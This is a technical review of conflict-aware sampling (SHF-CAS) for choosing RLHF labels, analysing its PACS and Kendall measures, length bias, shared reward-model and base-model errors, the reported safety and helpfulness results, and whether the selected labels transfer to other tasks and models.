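RLTHF can miss a labelling error if the reward model has learned to make the same error. The base model, which the developer already has, might catch the error because it hasn't trained on those labels. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model as a check. The method samples several responses to each prompt and tests whether the reward model gives its highest scores to the responses that the base model is most likely to write. People then label the prompts on which the two models differ most.

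Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS) is one way to find disagreement. An ensemble is another, but all its heads learn from the same labels. The base model learned most of its abilities from other text, so comparing against it could in principle expose errors that every head shares.

### Two measures of conflict

A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is negative, and closer to zero for likelier responses. Rewards are on a different scale, so the method standardises both: it subtracts the mean over the N responses to a prompt and divides by the standard deviation. The *Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score* (PACS) of a response is the gap between the two results:

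PACS = | (r − mean of r) / (SD of r) − (ℓ − mean of ℓ) / (SD of ℓ) |

Here r is the proxy reward of the response and ℓ is its log-probability under the base model. Suppose the base model writes four responses to one prompt. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, and the log-probabilities have a mean of −95 and a standard deviation of 18.0:

| Response | Reward | Log-probability | Standardised reward | Standardised log-probability | PACS |
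|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −120 | 1.34 | −1.39 | 2.73 |
| B | 1 | −100 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.72 |
| C | 0 | −90 | −0.45 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| D | −1 | −70 | −1.34 | 1.39 | 2.73 |

The mean PACS for this prompt is 1.73. Most of it comes from A, which has the highest reward and the lowest probability, and from D, which has the reverse.

The other measure looks only at rankings. It takes every pair of responses and counts a pair as concordant if the reward model and the base model put the same response first, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

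Kendall score = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the example, all six pairs are discordant, so the score is −1. Liu and colleagues call this measure the Kendall-Tau Distance, which is confusing because a higher value means the rankings are closer.

Neither measure accounts for how large the reward differences are. If the four rewards were 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, PACS and the Kendall score would be the same, but the reward model would give A only a 50.7% chance of beating D, compared with 95% in the original example. The method can therefore send people four responses that the reward model rates as practically equal. Requiring a minimum spread of rewards would be an easy safeguard.

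### The selection loop

The full algorithm works like this:

1. Sample N responses to every prompt from the base model and score them with the proxy reward.
2. Calculate each prompt's Kendall score, and drop the prompt unless the score is below a threshold τ.
3. Calculate PACS for the responses to the remaining prompts. Keep a prompt, with all its responses, if its mean PACS is above a threshold δ.
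4. If the selected responses exceed the labelling budget, keep those with the highest mean PACS. If no prompt qualifies, stop.
5. Ask people to label the selected responses, and fine-tune the reward model on the labels collected so far.
6. Train the policy against the refined reward model on the whole set of prompts, with PPO or a similar algorithm.
7. Put the new policy in place of the base model and the refined reward model in place of the proxy. Repeat until the budget or the maximum number of rounds runs out.

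Selection affects only what the reward model learns, because step 6 uses every prompt. The labels can therefore change the policy's behaviour on prompts that nobody judged, but only if the reward model generalises from the judged prompts.

The budget counts individual responses, while most reward models train on comparisons. With eight responses per prompt, a budget of 8,000 covers 1,000 prompts. Annotators could compare each prompt's responses in four separate pairs, which would cost $5,200 at Banerjee and colleagues' price, or in all 28 possible pairs, which would cost $36,400. The algorithm allows either, so a fair test against another selection rule would have to count comparisons.

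### Why the two measures overlap

Liu and colleagues describe PACS as a local measure and the Kendall score as a global one. But step 3 averages PACS over all the responses, and that average is closely related to the correlation between rewards and log-probabilities.

Call the standardised reward a, the standardised log-probability b, and their correlation ρ. If the standard deviations are population ones, which divide by N, then a² and b² both average exactly 1, and the average of ab is ρ. So

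average of (a − b)² = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

PACS is the absolute value of a − b. The average of a set of absolute values can never exceed the square root of the average of their squares, which gives

mean PACS ≤ √(2(1 − ρ))

In the example, ρ is −0.99, so the limit is 2.00, and the actual mean is 1.73. A prompt can reach a mean PACS of 1.6 only if 2(1 − ρ) is at least 2.56, which requires ρ to be −0.28 or lower. For any prompt that passes this threshold, rewards therefore tend to fall as log-probability rises, and the Kendall score will usually be negative too.

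In practice the requirement is usually much stricter. The limit is reached only when all the gaps are the same size, and real gaps vary. If rewards and log-probabilities jointly follow a bell curve, mean PACS over many responses is about 0.8 times the limit. The next table shows what this implies for the thresholds that Liu and colleagues tested:

| Threshold on mean PACS | Highest possible correlation | Correlation needed with bell-shaped scores | Matching Kendall score |
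|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | −0.54 | −0.36 |
| 1.5 | −0.13 | −0.77 | −0.56 |
| 1.6 | −0.28 | about −1 | about −1 |

At 1.6, bell-shaped scores qualify only if one ranking is nearly the reverse of the other. The experiments used eight responses per prompt, and samples that small vary a good deal around these figures. Even two unrelated sets of eight scores have a correlation of −0.28 or lower about a quarter of the time.

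The Kendall filter can drop a prompt that PACS alone would keep when one response is very unlike the rest. Suppose the two models rank seven similar responses identically, but the eighth has by far the highest reward and by far the lowest probability. The Kendall score is (21 − 7)/28 = 0.5, which suggests agreement, while mean PACS is about 1.32. A PACS threshold of 1.2 would keep the prompt, but a Kendall threshold of 0.5 or lower would drop it.

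Dropping this prompt may not be right. If the reward model is wrong about a rare response with a very high reward, a policy might learn to produce that response. Ranking prompts by their largest PACS instead of their mean would put this one near the top.

### The argument for labelling conflicts

The method treats fine-tuning as a way of combining what the base model and the reward model have learned. The argument for it assumes that the base model is strong, so its probabilities carry information about quality, and that agreement between the two models is therefore fairly safe. It also assumes that when they conflict, either one model can correct the other or neither has learned enough about the case, and that people can tell which is true.

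Whichever way a conflict runs, either model may be closer to what people want. This gives four types of conflict:

| | The reward model is closer to what people want | The base model is closer to what people want |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, low probability | A good response that the base model rarely gives, such as a clear refusal of a dangerous request | A bad response that the reward model overrates, such as a dangerous answer in a polite tone |
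| Low reward, high probability | A bad habit of the base model, such as helping with any request | A good response that the reward model underrates, such as safe advice on a sensitive subject |

In the left column, the reward model corrects the policy, so training on it should help. In the right column, training would teach the policy a fault or remove a good behaviour, so a label is most valuable in these cases. PACS is the same for all four cases because it measures only the size of the gap, not its direction or cause.

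Liu and colleagues designed their safety experiment to give the base model and the reward model complementary knowledge. Of the 19 categories of harm in their dataset, they fine-tuned the base model on seven and trained the reward model on eight, with one category in common. This left six categories for the base model alone, seven for the reward model alone, and five that neither was trained on. Those five are the natural place to look for what Liu and colleagues call *shared ignorance*.

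### Does probability track quality?

People have long used a text's probability under a language model as a rough guide to its quality. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that quality rises with probability at first, then falls once the text becomes more predictable than ordinary human writing, so the most likely answer to a question may be bland.

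Probability is an even worse guide to which of two answers people will prefer. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested four models that had already been through preference training, using pairs of answers that several people had judged. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability only 40–42% of the time, less often than chance. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the answer raised this to 53–54%. Models that had not yet had preference training also ranked answers poorly on most of the datasets in the study.

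This matters because conflict is useful only if it picks out the reward model's mistakes. A reward model can make many of them. When Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, had people compare answers from two policies to 1,000 prompts, their best reward model contradicted the people's choices about 40% of the time. Suppose a reward model is wrong on 40% of pairs, and its errors are independent of the base model's. The share of conflicting pairs on which it is wrong then depends on how well the base model's log-probabilities rank responses:

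| Pairs that log-probability ranks correctly | Pairs in conflict | Reward model wrong, among pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 52% | 33% |
| 54% | 49% | 44% |
| 80% | 44% | 73% |

The reward model would misrank 40% of randomly chosen pairs. Choosing conflicts yields a higher share of errors only if log-probability ranks more than half of all pairs correctly, and a much higher share only if it ranks far more than half correctly. If log-probability ranks 42% correctly, a developer looking for the reward model's mistakes would find more by picking pairs at random.

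Chen and colleagues' figures may be too pessimistic for SHF-CAS. The answers in their test came from other models and from people, whereas SHF-CAS compares responses that the base model wrote. Fine-tuning can also make probabilities more informative about the task, as Liu and colleagues presumably intended when they trained their base model on safety data. Before relying on the method, a developer can check how often the base model ranks pairs correctly. With 400 randomly chosen comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from chance.

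### Log-probability is not a reward

PACS treats log-probability as if it were the base model's own reward. But the solution of the KL-penalised objective also contains the reference model, so a model's implicit reward is β times the change in log-probability from the reference model, and not the log-probability itself. These can give opposite rankings. Suppose that the base model in the worked example had been through preference training with β = 0.25, and that the model before this training gave the four responses log-probabilities of −128, −104, −90 and −66:

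| Response | Log-probability before | Log-probability now | Change | Change × β | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −128 | −120 | +8 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −104 | −100 | +4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −90 | −90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −66 | −70 | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The base model's implicit rewards match the proxy rewards exactly, so the two models have learned the same preferences. Their Kendall score is still −1 because A was so unlikely to begin with.

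If an earlier version of the base model is available, a developer could use the change in log-probability instead of the raw value. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences to compare the values of two language models. It found that the raw difference can be very large for words that neither model would ever use, and it solves this by giving more weight to words that are likely under at least one model. Sampling responses from the base model should avoid the worst of that problem. The approach makes less sense for a base model that has only learned to imitate good answers, since it has no earlier preference training to recover.

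But a different argument for PACS does support using raw log-probability. The base model is about to become the reference model for the next stage of training. Training will try to make responses with a low probability and a high reward more common, so an error in their reward could do a lot of damage. On this view, conflict shows where training is likely to change behaviour, whether or not the two models disagree about quality, so it makes sense to check the reward model there first.

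For that purpose, though, standardising removes information the developer needs. Training reverses the order of two responses only if their reward gap divided by β exceeds their log-probability gap. In the example, A and D have a reward gap of 3 and a log-probability gap of 50, so β has to be below 0.06. With β = 0.1, the best policy would still make D e²⁰ (about 500 million) times as likely as A, despite PACS values of 2.73. A selection rule based on this argument would use r/β and log-probability on their original scales.

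Lu and colleagues built SEAM, a measure closer to this idea. For each prompt, they collect responses known to be worse than a reference answer and record how much the reward model overrates each one. They give more weight to responses that the policy is more likely to write, after adjusting for length. The version that worked least well used responses designed to fool the reward model, which the policy would almost never have written.

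Unlike PACS, SEAM requires a good reference answer for every prompt, but it measures errors directly instead of inferring them from disagreement. When Lu and colleagues removed the 20% of prompts with the worst scores, the trained policy improved by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. Keeping the worst-scoring prompts and giving both models extra training data based on them worked about as well as adding such data for every prompt. This supports the idea that mismatches between a reward model and a policy can show where more supervision would help.

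### The blind spot of confident agreement

If two models order a pair of responses differently, one of them must be right, unless people have no preference. The errors the models share are therefore all in pairs they order the same way, and a rule that selects prompts where they order most pairs differently will tend to miss these errors.

How many errors this hides depends on how accurate the models are and how often they fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and c is the correlation between their errors, then

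P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the two models misjudge 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of false claims, so disagreement reveals nine-tenths of the better model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for one of their methods, both are wrong on 2.3%, and disagreement reveals only about half of those mistakes.

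One study trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open models to judge factual claims. Disagreement between two of these classifiers revealed only about two-fifths of the more accurate one's errors. Ranking responses is a different task, so the figure may not apply to SHF-CAS, but it shows that looking for disagreement can miss many errors.

A reward model and a base model are likely to share errors, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. Christian and colleagues used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one based on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The log-probabilities of the underlying language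 models showed the same difference. If the base model and the reward model both come from Gemma, a bias of this kind produces no conflict. Liu and colleagues used Pythia models for both.

Preference training might replace many of these inherited biases. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examines how a reward model's preferences change when irrelevant text is added before a response. It finds that different base models start with distinct biases but end up with similar ones after reward training. The base model would then expose these biases more easily, since it wouldn't share the ones that came from the preference data. Both findings can be true, because the two papers measure different biases.

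Gorbett and colleagues found that using a reward model from another family helped little. For the same method, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Accuracy mattered more than model family. A stronger base model should make fewer errors, though *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models also tend to agree more often when they are both wrong.

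Training can make an error that the reward model shares with the base model much more frequent. Suppose the base model gives a bad answer 60% of the time and a good one 40% of the time, and the reward model scores the bad one 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the best policy under that reward gives the bad answer 99.6% of the time. This weakens a possible defence of SHF-CAS, that shared errors are less urgent because training on a reward that favours what the base model already does may change little and leave the developer no worse off. The developer also started alignment training to correct the base model's faults, and SHF-CAS would never send this one to an annotator.

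The blind spot can grow from round to round, because SHF-CAS replaces the base model with the policy it has just trained. If the four responses from the worked example are not chosen for labelling and their rewards stay the same, training with β = 0.05 adds 40, 20, 0 and −20 to their log-probabilities, apart from a constant. The log-probabilities become −80, −80, −90 and −90. Two pairs are now tied and the other four are concordant, so the Kendall score rises from −1 to 0.67. The conflict disappears whether or not the rewards were right. Keeping the original base model for the comparison would avoid this, and using part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen prompts would give people some chance of finding the shared errors.

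### Shared ignorance and opposite rankings

Liu and colleagues argue that conflicts often mark subjects on which neither model has learned enough. But two models that have learned nothing about a subject should produce unrelated rankings, with a correlation around zero, not opposite ones. If their scores were normally distributed, their mean PACS would be about 1.13. Prompts on such a subject could easily pass a threshold of 1.0, but they would reach 1.5 or 1.6 only by chance.

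A high threshold therefore favours prompts on which something pushes the two rankings in opposite directions. The cause could be the complementary knowledge that the method is meant to find. For example, if the reward model has learned to penalise a type of harmful answer that the base model often gives, rewards will fall as probability rises. The cause could also be a feature that has little to do with alignment, most likely length.

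### How length can produce conflict

Every extra token adds a negative term to a response's log-probability, so long responses nearly always have lower log-probabilities than short ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes how this biases methods that use sequence probability to measure a model's uncertainty, making them rate longer answers as more uncertain.

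Length alone could explain the worked example. Suppose A, B, C and D are 120, 100, 90 and 70 tokens long, and the base model's average log-probability per token is −1 for each response. The totals are then exactly −120, −100, −90 and −70. Per token, all four responses are equally likely under the base model, so there is no ranking for the reward model to disagree with. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores would still produce a Kendall score of −1 when compared with the totals.

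Many reward models do prefer longer responses. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and the scores of a standard Bradley-Terry reward model. If log-probability depended on length alone, its correlation with reward would be −0.533, and the mean PACS would be about 1.40 if scores were normally distributed. This would exceed the lower thresholds that Liu and colleagues tried, even if the models did not differ in knowledge. However, the 0.533 correlation was measured across a whole benchmark and could be weaker among responses to a single prompt.

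Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that efforts to remove the preference for long answers have led some of them to prefer short wrong answers to correct ones. Since the base model also gives short answers higher log-probabilities, this bias makes it and the reward model appear to agree. The same base model could therefore conflict often with one reward model and rarely with another, mainly because the two reward models treat length differently.

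The simplest correction is to divide log-probability by the number of tokens, as Lu and colleagues do in SEAM. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) instead estimates how a score changes with length and subtracts that trend. For tasks where length affects quality, it uses some quality labels to avoid removing real differences. PACS could use the same correction, because the developer already has thousands of sampled responses from which to estimate the trend.

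There is a reasonable case for not dividing log-probability by length. *UMAS* (2026) uses log-probability to predict whether a system of several language models has answered a question correctly, and dividing by length made its predictions worse. To check that its score isn't merely a measure of length, the paper tests the score within groups of questions whose responses are similar in length, and shows that it improves predictions that already take length into account. But predicting whether an answer is correct differs from predicting which answer people prefer, and Chen and colleagues found that dividing by length helped for preferences.

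The same check would work for SHF-CAS. A developer could calculate PACS only among responses of similar length and count how many selected prompts still qualify. If most drop out, the method has mostly been selecting prompts for which the base model wrote both long and short answers.

### Can people settle the conflict?

Annotators only choose the better response, and the reward model is then trained on their choices, so they don't have to work out which model is at fault. In the worked example, the reward model gives A a 95% chance of beating D, so a label that favours D pushes the reward gap about 20 times as hard as one that favours A. Labelling a conflict therefore has the most effect when the reward model is wrong, which is an advantage as long as the labels are reliable.

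But people can share a reward model's biases, since reward models learn many of them from human labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators systematically favour responses that flatter or agree with the user, and that the responses people choose tend to be longer. If a conflict arises because the reward model overrates long answers, the annotator may well choose the long answer too, and the label would then strengthen the bias it was meant to correct.

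Shared ignorance is harder still, because a subject that neither model has learned much about, such as an unusual drug interaction, may be one that few annotators understand. Liu, Zeng and colleagues' results with Skywork-Reward-V2 suggest that guidelines and search tools make human checking much more useful, so a developer could spend more time and money on each conflict than on an ordinary comparison. Judging whether a response helps with an obviously dangerous request should be easier, and the premise is most plausible there. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues used reward models and GPT-4o in place of human annotators, so they did not test whether people can resolve the conflicts SHF-CAS finds.

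## Conflict-aware sampling on safety and helpfulness: results and transfer

Liu and colleagues tested SHF-CAS on making a model safer and on making it more helpful. It beat random selection on both tasks at every threshold they reported. But some of their other results are hard to explain, and the experiments don't test whether labels chosen for one task or model would help with another.

### The two experiments

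The safety experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 73,900 training and 8,200 test comparisons in which annotators marked the safer of two responses. The base model, Pythia-6.9B, and the reward model, Pythia-1B, were trained on mostly different categories of harm.

For helpfulness, Liu and colleagues used HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned the same kind of base model on 30% of the training data and trained the reward model on another 30%, with a 10% overlap in prompts. They don't mention dividing this data by subject, so the reward model was probably weaker than the base model but not ignorant of particular topics. They call it helpfulness data, but the 161,000 comparisons they report match the size of the whole dataset, including the harmlessness part, so the safety and helpfulness tasks may overlap.

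They sampled eight responses to each training prompt and used a gold reward model to label them. The gold model for safety had seven billion parameters and was trained on all of PKU-SafeRLHF. The one for helpfulness was of similar size and was trained on several public datasets. They repeated each run with GPT-4o as the annotator. They trained each policy with PPO and scored it with the gold model.

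Liu and colleagues ran only one round of refinement and set no limit on the number of labels. A higher threshold meant fewer labels, but they don't say how many. The annotator would have judged about 5,900 responses if 1% of the safety prompts passed the threshold, and about 118,000 if 20% passed. We therefore can't work out what the method would cost with human annotators.

### Better than random at every threshold

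The random baseline used as many question-answer pairs as SHF-CAS selected at the same threshold. The table shows the average gold reward. Lower is better for safety, and higher is better for helpfulness:

| Task | PACS threshold | Random, gold-model labels | SHF-CAS, gold-model labels | Random, GPT-4o labels | SHF-CAS, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 | 2.04 | 1.31 |
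| Safety | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
| Safety | 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

SHF-CAS was ahead in all 12 comparisons. PPO with the original reward model and RSO, a method that samples responses and filters them by proxy reward, both did worse than every entry in the table. PPO scored 3.92 on safety and −2.32 on helpfulness, and RSO scored 2.84 and −1.02.

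The results with GPT-4o labels are more convincing because a different model, the gold model, supplied the final scores. A policy that had only learned GPT-4o's quirks would not necessarily score well with that model. Oddly, GPT-4o's labels led to better safety scores than the gold model's own labels did.

Liu and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, with no range across repeated runs. They say that GPT-4o compared the policies' responses directly, but their results section reports no win rates. They promise an appendix with more thresholds, further rounds of refinement and details of the setup, but the December 2025 preprint ends at its reference list, and the AAAI conference's page for the published version lists no supplement.

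### Why did fewer random labels work better?

Random selection improved sharply as the threshold rose, even though the threshold affects it only by reducing the number of examples. With gold-model labels, its safety score improved by 2.91 points, from 2.27 to −0.64. SHF-CAS improved by 4.49 points over the same range. On helpfulness, random selection gained 0.81 points and SHF-CAS gained 1.03.

About two-thirds of the improvement on safety at high thresholds, and nearly four-fifths on helpfulness, also appeared with random examples. This undermines one of Liu and colleagues' main conclusions, that stronger conflicts make more useful examples, which they base on the better results at high thresholds. The improvement also wasn't steady, since SHF-CAS did no better at the middle threshold than at the lowest on either task, except for a small gain on safety with GPT-4o labels.

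One possible explanation is the way the random baseline worked. Liu and colleagues write that they trained the policy with PPO on the randomly sampled pairs. Their table also names an annotator for each random run, which suggests that they also used the pairs to refine the reward model, as in SHF-CAS. If they trained the policy only on those pairs, a smaller set could have meant less training against a flawed reward, and so less over-optimisation. SHF-CAS trains its policy on the whole dataset, so in that case the two methods would differ in more than how they choose what to label.

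Fine-tuning on many new labels may also have damaged the small reward model, or results may vary a lot between runs. The table doesn't give the base model's score before PPO, so we can't tell whether the weaker runs made it worse. A simple control would separate the effect of the number of labels from that of the strength of the conflicts. It would keep the threshold at 1.4 but label only as many prompts as pass at 1.6, chosen at random from those that pass at 1.4.

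### Agreement scores that contradict each other

Liu and colleagues also measured how well each trained policy agreed with the gold reward model, again using PACS and the Kendall score. These are the safety results with gold-model labels:

| Threshold | Random, PACS | Random, Kendall | SHF-CAS, PACS | SHF-CAS, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.063 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.0019 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.036 | 0.32 |
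| 1.6 | 1.35 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Liu and colleagues write that the Kendall score falls slightly as the threshold rises, but their table shows it rising from 0.0019 to 0.34 for SHF-CAS and from 0.0007 to 0.11 with GPT-4o labels. They explain the supposed fall by saying that a safer model's remaining conflicts are subtle, which could still help explain why PACS rises.

The scores at 1.4 are stranger. The PACS is only 0.0003, so the two rankings should be almost identical and the Kendall score should be close to 1, but it is almost exactly 0.

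Nearly identical outputs could produce this combination, though this is an inference and Liu and colleagues don't mention it. If a policy gives the same response all eight times, the rewards and log-probabilities don't vary. Standardising them would divide zero by zero, which code often avoids by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Every standardised score is then 0, and so is PACS. All 28 pairs are tied, so none counts as concordant or discordant, and the Kendall score is also 0.

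Alignment training can reduce variety this much. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, sampled 16 summaries of each article from models trained on a larger model's output. Models trained with several of the methods scored 0.07–0.08 on a measure of how much the summaries differed in meaning, compared with 0.46 for a model that had only imitated human summaries. The model trained with PPO, the method Liu and colleagues used, scored 0.22.

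At 1.5, PACS is 0.036 and the Kendall score is 0.32. Identical outputs can't explain these scores, but two distinct outputs per prompt might. Suppose a policy gives one response seven times and another once, and the more likely response also has the higher reward. After standardising, the two values on each scale match exactly, so PACS is 0. Seven of the 28 pairs are concordant and the rest are tied, which gives a Kendall score of 0.25. But PACS would stay this low across the test set only if the gold model almost always gave the more likely response the higher reward. Counting the distinct responses to each prompt would be an easy way to check this explanation. A calculation error is also possible.

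If the policy did collapse, the gold reward on safety could be misleading, because one cautious answer might score reasonably well on many harmful prompts. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained on HH-RLHF that refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a held-out one penalised them. A safety test with only harmful prompts would not reveal this problem.

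### Five kinds of transfer

Liu and colleagues' two tasks show that the procedure can work more than once. But "transfer" can mean several other things, and a developer might care about any of them:

| What transfers | What a test would show | Evidence for SHF-CAS |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure | Running it again, with new labels, helps on a second task | Yes, on two tasks |
| The threshold | A setting chosen on one task works well on another | Weak evidence against |
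| Labels, between tasks | Labels chosen for one task improve another | Not tested |
| Labels, between models | Labels chosen with one model improve another | Not tested |
| The refined reward model | It gives good scores in categories that nobody labelled | Not tested separately |

The procedure's success on both tasks is encouraging, but both experiments used Pythia models. Other selection rules have worked on several datasets too, as Melikidze and colleagues found with DRTS and DeltaUCB. Even if a method works with several models, its labels may not be reusable. For example, *Data-DPO* (2026) beat random selection when choosing training data for vision-language models from two families, but those tests don't show that data chosen for one model helped another.

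The threshold seems to transfer poorly between tasks. The only value tested on both, 1.5, gave the best result for helpfulness. On safety, with gold-model labels, it gave a score of 1.60, which is 4.5 points worse than the score at a threshold of 1.6. On both tasks the highest threshold tested gave the best result, so the best value could be higher still. A developer without a gold reward would also need another way to choose the threshold. Setting a labelling budget and taking the prompts with the highest PACS would avoid that choice, though the right budget might also vary by task.

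### Reusing labels with another model

Labeled examples often remain in use long after developers have replaced the model that chose them. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested the effect of this by using one model to choose training examples and training a different model on them. On four text-classification datasets, the second model beat one trained on random examples in only 37.5% of cases, compared with 60.9% when the same model was used for both.

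Some of the losses were large. In one test on customer reviews, a convolutional network reached 71.7% accuracy with examples it had chosen itself, 70.6% with random examples, and 68.2% with examples chosen by a different type of network. But when the task was to find names of people, places and organisations in text, examples chosen by another model consistently helped. The classification results are old, and the models had little or no pretraining, so they show that reuse can fail but not how often it would fail today.

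Reusing data gave better results with pretrained models. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested 72 combinations of dataset, selection rule and model pair, using BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Compared with random selection, reused data helped in 40 cases, made no clear difference in 15 and hurt in 17. With the first 500 labels of each run left out, reuse helped in 56 cases and hurt in five. This suggests that reuse is riskiest with small labelling budgets, which are the usual reason for using active selection.

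The selection rule mattered more than the choice of models. Reuse hurt in 11 of 24 cases with a rule that took the most uncertain examples, but in only two of 24 with BADGE, a rule that selects examples that are both uncertain and varied. Jelenić and colleagues also measured how similar each batch of a model's selections was to the batch the other model would have selected. Data transferred better when the selections were more similar, but the correlations were weak, between 0.11 and 0.38 in absolute value.

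PACS has no term for variety and depends on the log-probabilities of one base model, so its selections might transfer less well than BADGE's. A developer can get an early indication before buying any labels by calculating PACS with two base models and counting the selected prompts they share. A small overlap would suggest poor transfer, though it wouldn't prove that the labels can't be reused.

Safety data chosen with one classifier has also helped train another. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, used a BERT model to choose Reddit posts about subjects such as self-harm and medical emergencies. They took posts the model was uncertain about from different clusters of the data, which also found more examples of the rarest category. People labelled 100 posts, and GPT-3.5 wrote five variations of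 each. RoBERTa, which had played no part in choosing the posts, reached an F1 score of 71.5 when trained on this data and 66.0 when trained on a random selection with the same number of variations. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and here it weights every category equally.

There is some evidence for generative models too. *An Active Learning Framework for Inclusive Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reused actively chosen data to train Mistral 7B to write replies to hateful messages. Of the resulting replies, 89.3% were effective, compared with 85.8% after standard fine-tuning. On a second task, rewriting offensive text, the model already did very well and improved little. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), comparisons between actions collected with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model helped a four-billion-parameter one carry out household tasks in a text simulation.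 However, the baseline for the smaller model was training without those comparisons, not with randomly chosen ones.

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence for alignment training. They trained small models on a sample of comparisons, then used those models' implicit rewards and a separate reward model to choose comparisons for larger models. The larger Llama, Mistral and Qwen models scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the chosen 10% of UltraFeedback than when trained on all of it. The comparisons already had labels, so this saved training time but not annotators' time.

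Deng and colleagues also found that reward gaps calculated by Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with gaps from a separate reward model. If log-probabilities behave similarly, conflicts found with one model might be useful for another in the same family. But PACS also depends on the proxy reward, so replacing the reward model could change which examples it selects even if the base model stayed the same.

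Changing the training algorithm seems to cause fewer problems, at least with data cleaning. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B on cleaned comparisons with several algorithms besides DPO and found that cleaning still helped in most settings. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), a rule based on DPO's implicit reward selected data that worked well for training both reward models and policies. Melikidze and colleagues' results were less encouraging, because the rule that produced the best policies also produced the worst reward models.

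### Unseen categories and other tasks

The safety experiment does not test whether a refined reward model can handle unfamiliar kinds of harm. Five categories of harm were missing from both models' original training data, but Liu and colleagues looked for conflicts across the whole training set, so some of the new labels could have come from those categories. They also report one average score for the full test set. To test generalisation, they would have needed to keep some categories out of the labelling and score them separately.

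The paper includes an example of the problem. A user asks how to trick foreigners into fighting in a war. The base model's response recommends telling recruits about the dangers and obtaining their consent, but the reward model gives it a low score of −3.69. The prompt belongs to a category, endangering national security, that neither model had trained on. Labels could correct this score, but one example can't show whether the correction would spread to similar prompts.

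Karouzos and colleagues tested generalisation between categories directly, without active selection. They trained a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF's cybercrime comparisons, then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to PPO. OpenAI's moderation system judged 39.5% of the resulting policy's responses to prompts about violence and physical harm safe, compared with 32.9% for the original model. The policy reached only 43.9% on cybercrime, so training had hardly made it safe even in the category the reward model was trained on, and the low score on violence isn't clear evidence of a failure to generalise.

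KTO, another training method, did much better with the same kind of data. It trains a policy on individual responses marked as desirable or undesirable. When Karouzos and colleagues applied it directly to OLMo-3-7B with only cybercrime labels, the share of safe responses rose from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence. Labels from one category can clearly help with another, but the result depends a good deal on the training method.

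Reward models can also generalise what they learn about harm. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful advice on subjects such as law, medicine and personal finance. This preference spread to general questions outside those subjects, while a harmless preference for politer responses did not. Correct safety labels might therefore help on prompts that people did not judge, but consistent labelling mistakes could spread too.

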